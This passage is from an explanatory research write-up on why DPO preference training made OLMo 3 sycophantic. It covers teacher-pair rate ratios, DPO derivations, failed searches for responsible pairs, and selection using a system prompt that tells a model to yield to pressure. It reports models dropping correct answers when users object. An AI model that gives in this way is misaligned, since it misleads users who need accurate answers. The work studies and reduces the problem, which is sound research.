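| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
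| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. In a line fitted to the published rates, the student's rate rises by about 4 percentage points each time the ratio doubles. The judged half of OLMo 3's data also fell near the line when Blank and colleagues averaged the rates of the many models that wrote its answers.

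The first and last rows use the same answers with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels cut the rate from 38.1 percent (the paper's text gives 35) to 0.6 percent, well below the student's starting rate. But it also taught the student to prefer a much weaker model's answers. The student's accuracy on MMLU, the exam that supplied the questions, fell from 56 to 39 percent, partly because it often ran out of space before giving an answer. When the user named a wrong option, the student still went along with it 82 percent of the time.

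The correlation depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest teacher and by far the least sycophantic. Without the six datasets that include it, R² drops to about 0.2. Larger teachers also tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio could be a proxy for a difference in size or ability. Predicting that the rate rises when the larger teacher writes the chosen answers, and falls otherwise, gets the direction right for 14 of the 16 datasets. Using the more sycophantic teacher instead of the larger one also gets 14 right.

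Results from two model families support different rules. In OLMo 2, the smaller teacher is more sycophantic, and the students' sycophancy changed in line with that of the preferred teacher, though one of the two changes was tiny. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its answers nearly doubled the student's sycophancy rate. This may be because six of the 11 objections contain a command, such as "Correct yourself", and a student that learns from a more capable teacher to follow instructions more closely gives in to them.

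### Why a ratio could matter

The DPO objective gives a reason to expect a ratio of the two teachers' rates rather than the chosen teacher's rate alone. Let *p*C(*y*) be the probability that the chosen teacher answers a given prompt with *y*, and *p*R(*y*) the probability that the rejected teacher does.

1. Take two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, one from each teacher. The odds that *y*₁ is the chosen one are *p*C(*y*₁)*p*R(*y*₂) to *p*R(*y*₁)*p*C(*y*₂).
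2. The logarithm of these odds is log[*p*C(*y*₁)/*p*R(*y*₁)] − log[*p*C(*y*₂)/*p*R(*y*₂)].
3. The average DPO loss is lowest when β*m*, the margin times β, equals this number for every pair of answers.
4. The margin is itself a difference between the two answers' values of log[*p*(*y*)/*p*ref(*y*)]. Matching the two expressions gives

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*ref(*y*) × [*p*C(*y*)/*p*R(*y*)]^(1/β)

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* without assuming that the chosen answers are better. Full training multiplies the student's original probability for each answer by a power of the ratio of the two teachers' probabilities for it, so an answer that is rare for both teachers can still become common for the student.

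When the prompt is an objection to a correct answer, Qwen3-32B is 23 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in and 0.87 times as likely to stand firm. With β = 1, the student's odds of giving in would therefore rise by a factor of 26, so a student that started out giving in 12.5 percent of the time would end at 79 percent. With β = 5, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.9, and the same student would end at about 22 percent. These figures are not forecasts for OLMo 3, whose loss also divides by answer length.

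The formula applies to each prompt separately, and the preference data contain almost no prompts in which a user disputes an answer, so it can't directly explain how the student learns to handle objections. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response never occurs in the data. That can't hold exactly in a neural network, where all prompts share the same weights, but it means that any change in how the student handles objections has to come from generalization. When Blank and colleagues use the teachers' sycophancy rates, they assume that the contrast between the teachers carries over from ordinary prompts to objections.

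### Contrast or imitation?

A student could also become more sycophantic by imitating a sycophantic teacher. To separate the two explanations, Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo 3 SFT model on just the chosen answers from the full preference set. Its sycophancy rate rose to 21.3 percent, an increase a little under half as large as the one from DPO. Imitation therefore has some effect, but most of the increase from DPO requires the rejected answers.

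They then trained on the full set with six other objectives that use both chosen and rejected answers: KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO. The students gave in 32.4 to 44.5 percent of the time, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of DPO's loss. The highest figure, from one version of APO, is unreliable because nearly half of that student's second answers contained no recognizable choice. ORPO's 44.1 percent is more reliable because almost all of its answers contained one, but ORPO used a higher learning rate than DPO.

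The rates also fit the idea that DPO pushes a model further in the direction of the difference between two answers than either answer goes. Geng and colleagues had demonstrated this effect with section headings. Here, the student trained on the original delta pairs gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3-32B, the more sycophantic of its teachers.

The student's rate depended heavily on which model wrote the rejected answers, ranging from 15.8 to 38.1 percent when Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer. But Pan and colleagues found that the quality of rejected answers made little difference to a model's general performance after DPO, so a developer who checks only benchmark scores could easily treat the choice of rejected teacher as unimportant.

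### The search for guilty pairs

The most obvious pairs to check are those in which a user disputes a correct answer and the chosen reply gives in. Only the 10,000 multi-turn pairs could contain such an exchange. A keyword search narrowed these to 257 candidates, and a model identified 11 of them in which the user corrected a fact. In all 11, both answers made the correction, which usually added something an earlier reply had missed, and the chosen answer was better.

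The data might instead reward agreement in general. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge, for all 259,786 pairs, whether the user's message expressed a position and how far each answer endorsed it. They did not show it which answer was chosen. About 5.9 percent of chosen answers agreed with the user, compared with 6.4 percent of rejected ones.

The pairs in which only one answer agreed point even more clearly away from sycophancy:

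| User's position | Pairs where one answer agreed | Agreeing answer was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Can't be verified | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

Read literally, these pairs teach the model to correct users who are wrong. This seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues, whose probe placed chosen answers slightly further along a sycophancy direction than rejected ones. But that direction may partly measure a cheerful tone, whereas the judge was told not to count warmth or praise as agreement.

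Blank and colleagues also used Goodfire's method, which had worked on harmful compliance in OLMo 2, because a probe can pick up patterns that a reader would miss. They built the behavior vector from answers to the sycophancy test and used it to rank the preference pairs. Removing as many as 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

### Selecting pairs with a system prompt

The last method they tried, logit-linear selection, is meant to find pairs that teach a behavior without showing it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* to explain how ordinary-looking data can teach unexpected traits. The method needs a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that describes the behavior. Blank and colleagues screened 12 prompts and chose one that told the model to yield to social pressure and change any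 disputed answer. This prompt raised the SFT model's rate from 22.6 to 38.6 percent on a separate set of questions. An instruction to be "extremely sycophantic" barely changed the rate.

Each preference pair then gets a score in three steps:

1. Compute the log-probability of each answer with and without the system prompt.
2. Subtract to find how much the system prompt raises each answer's log-probability.
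3. Subtract the rejected answer's increase from the chosen answer's, and divide by the combined length of the two.

Suppose the system prompt raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowers the rejected answer's from −44 to −45. The changes are 2 and −1, so their difference is 3. If each answer has 20 tokens, the score is 3/40, or 0.075. Training on the pair should make the model behave slightly more as if it had received that prompt.

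Syla and Li (2026) explain in *Lecture 20* why such small effects might matter. They assume that an answer's log-probability is roughly the dot product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and answer together. Adding the instruction moves the first vector in a direction *v*, and the score before dividing by length measures how far a pair points along *v*. Training without a system prompt moves the model's default vector toward the sum of the pairs' vectors.

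For example, suppose each pair contributes 0.01 along *v* and a random push of size 1 in other directions. After 100 pairs, the contributions along *v* add up to 1, while the random pushes, which mostly cancel, typically add up to about 10. After 25,000 pairs, the totals are 250 along *v* and about 158 from the random pushes.

The method worked on an older Tülu preference set, both in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* and for Blank and colleagues, but it had almost no effect on OLMo 3's delta pairs. In 24 training runs with Aden-Ali and colleagues' settings, students trained on the 25,000 top-scoring pairs were less than 3 percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo 3's own DPO settings there was no difference, and removing the top 25,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy either.

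Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal for sycophancy is spread across the delta pairs, so a model learns about as much sycophancy from randomly selected pairs as from chosen ones. The test could also have missed a difference, because the scores used only the first 20 tokens of each answer and the random pairs apparently came from a pool that excluded negative scores. However, neither feature prevented a clear result on the older Tülu data.

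### Why a good ranking could still fail

Blank and colleagues also trained on random samples of the delta pairs:

| Delta pairs used | Student's rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All 125,000 | 38.1% |

About 75,000 delta pairs were enough to match the released DPO model's 31.6 percent. The full preference set has about 260,000 pairs, so removing 60,000 leaves 200,000. If the signal were spread evenly across the full set, the remaining pairs would be far more than enough to match that figure, whichever pairs the ranking removed.

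Even a ranking that found stronger pairs could fail. If the top 60,000 pairs carried twice the average signal, removing them would still leave the signal of 140,000 average pairs. For the remaining signal to fall below that of 75,000 average pairs, the removed pairs would need to carry about three times the average.

This reading simplifies the data, because judged pairs produce less sycophancy than delta pairs. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs came from the delta half, about 65,000 delta pairs would remain, and by the table's figures those alone would still give a rate of around 30 percent. The same difference between the halves weakens Blank and colleagues' claim that a developer could discard over 70 percent of the data without affecting sycophancy. The claim follows if the remaining pairs are all delta pairs, but a random sample from the full set would contain only about half delta pairs.

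The arithmetic shows only that the filter could have failed even with a good ranking. Blank and colleagues built the probe from very short answers to exam questions, so it may be a poor match for long answers to everyday requests. The random samples also differ in the number of training steps, so the curve combines the effects of more data and more training. Removing the whole delta half eliminated 55 percent of the increase in sycophancy, which is better evidence for a diffuse signal.

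### What a gradient ranking would have to show

Blank and colleagues did not try gradient-based ranking, so their results don't rule out that it would find a smaller group of responsible pairs. Their test is unusually well suited to gradients because the second answer is a single letter. φ can therefore be the log-probability of the three wrong letters combined, minus that of the right one, which is very close to the behavior itself. Dutulescu and colleagues' work also shows that computing gradients for a preference set of this size is feasible.

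Sycophancy could be traced to particular pairs only if removing the top-ranked ones lowered its rate clearly more than removing the same number of random delta pairs. The comparison should use only delta pairs, because a ranking could otherwise succeed just by telling the two halves apart. It would also need several training runs per condition.

If the signal is diffuse, a correct gradient method should instead give most delta pairs small positive scores of similar size. Removing pairs would then be a poor test of the method, but the method's scores, summed over each dataset, should still predict the students' rates for the 16 combinations of teachers. The combination of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B would be especially informative, because the teachers' own rates predict the wrong direction there.

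### Choosing teachers instead of examples

When the prompts stayed the same but the teachers changed, the student's sycophancy rate ranged from 0.2 to 38.1 percent. Deleting tens of thousands of highly ranked pairs hardly changed it. Sycophancy may therefore come from the choice of the two teacher models rather than from any particular preference pair. If so, an investigator would learn more by asking how the student would have behaved with other teachers than by asking how it would have behaved without certain examples.

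*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) explains why a fixed pair of teachers is risky. If one teacher uses bulleted lists in 80 percent of its answers and the other in 30 percent, a rule based only on lists can identify the chosen answer 75 percent of the time. In general, the rule's accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the two rates. More data doesn't help, because every new preference pair has the same bias. When many models write the answers, the bias varies from pair to pair and partly cancels.

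A developer can correct for a bias that is visible in the answers. For example, Ettinger and colleagues noticed that larger models write longer answers, and limited the length difference between the two answers in each of OLMo 3's chat and multi-turn pairs to 100 tokens. They could not have used a similar filter to remove answers that give in under pressure, because the data contain almost none.

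Using more teachers may also improve ability. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on preference data from many models and a judge, which raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Using a single pair of teachers barely changed the average. Geng and colleagues had matched Tülu 3 with a single pair, so the disadvantage of using one pair may depend on the student. Curci and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and OLMo 3's judged pairs still raised it, so a larger pool of teachers may reduce the problem without eliminating it.

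Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. This is easy to check before training, but it isn't sufficient. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B have similar rates, and their student's rate still rose from 12.5 to 24.5 percent. A short trial run would be a useful second check. With the original teachers, 20,000 pairs were enough to raise the rate by more than 5 percentage points, so a developer could detect the problem before generating the rest of the dataset.
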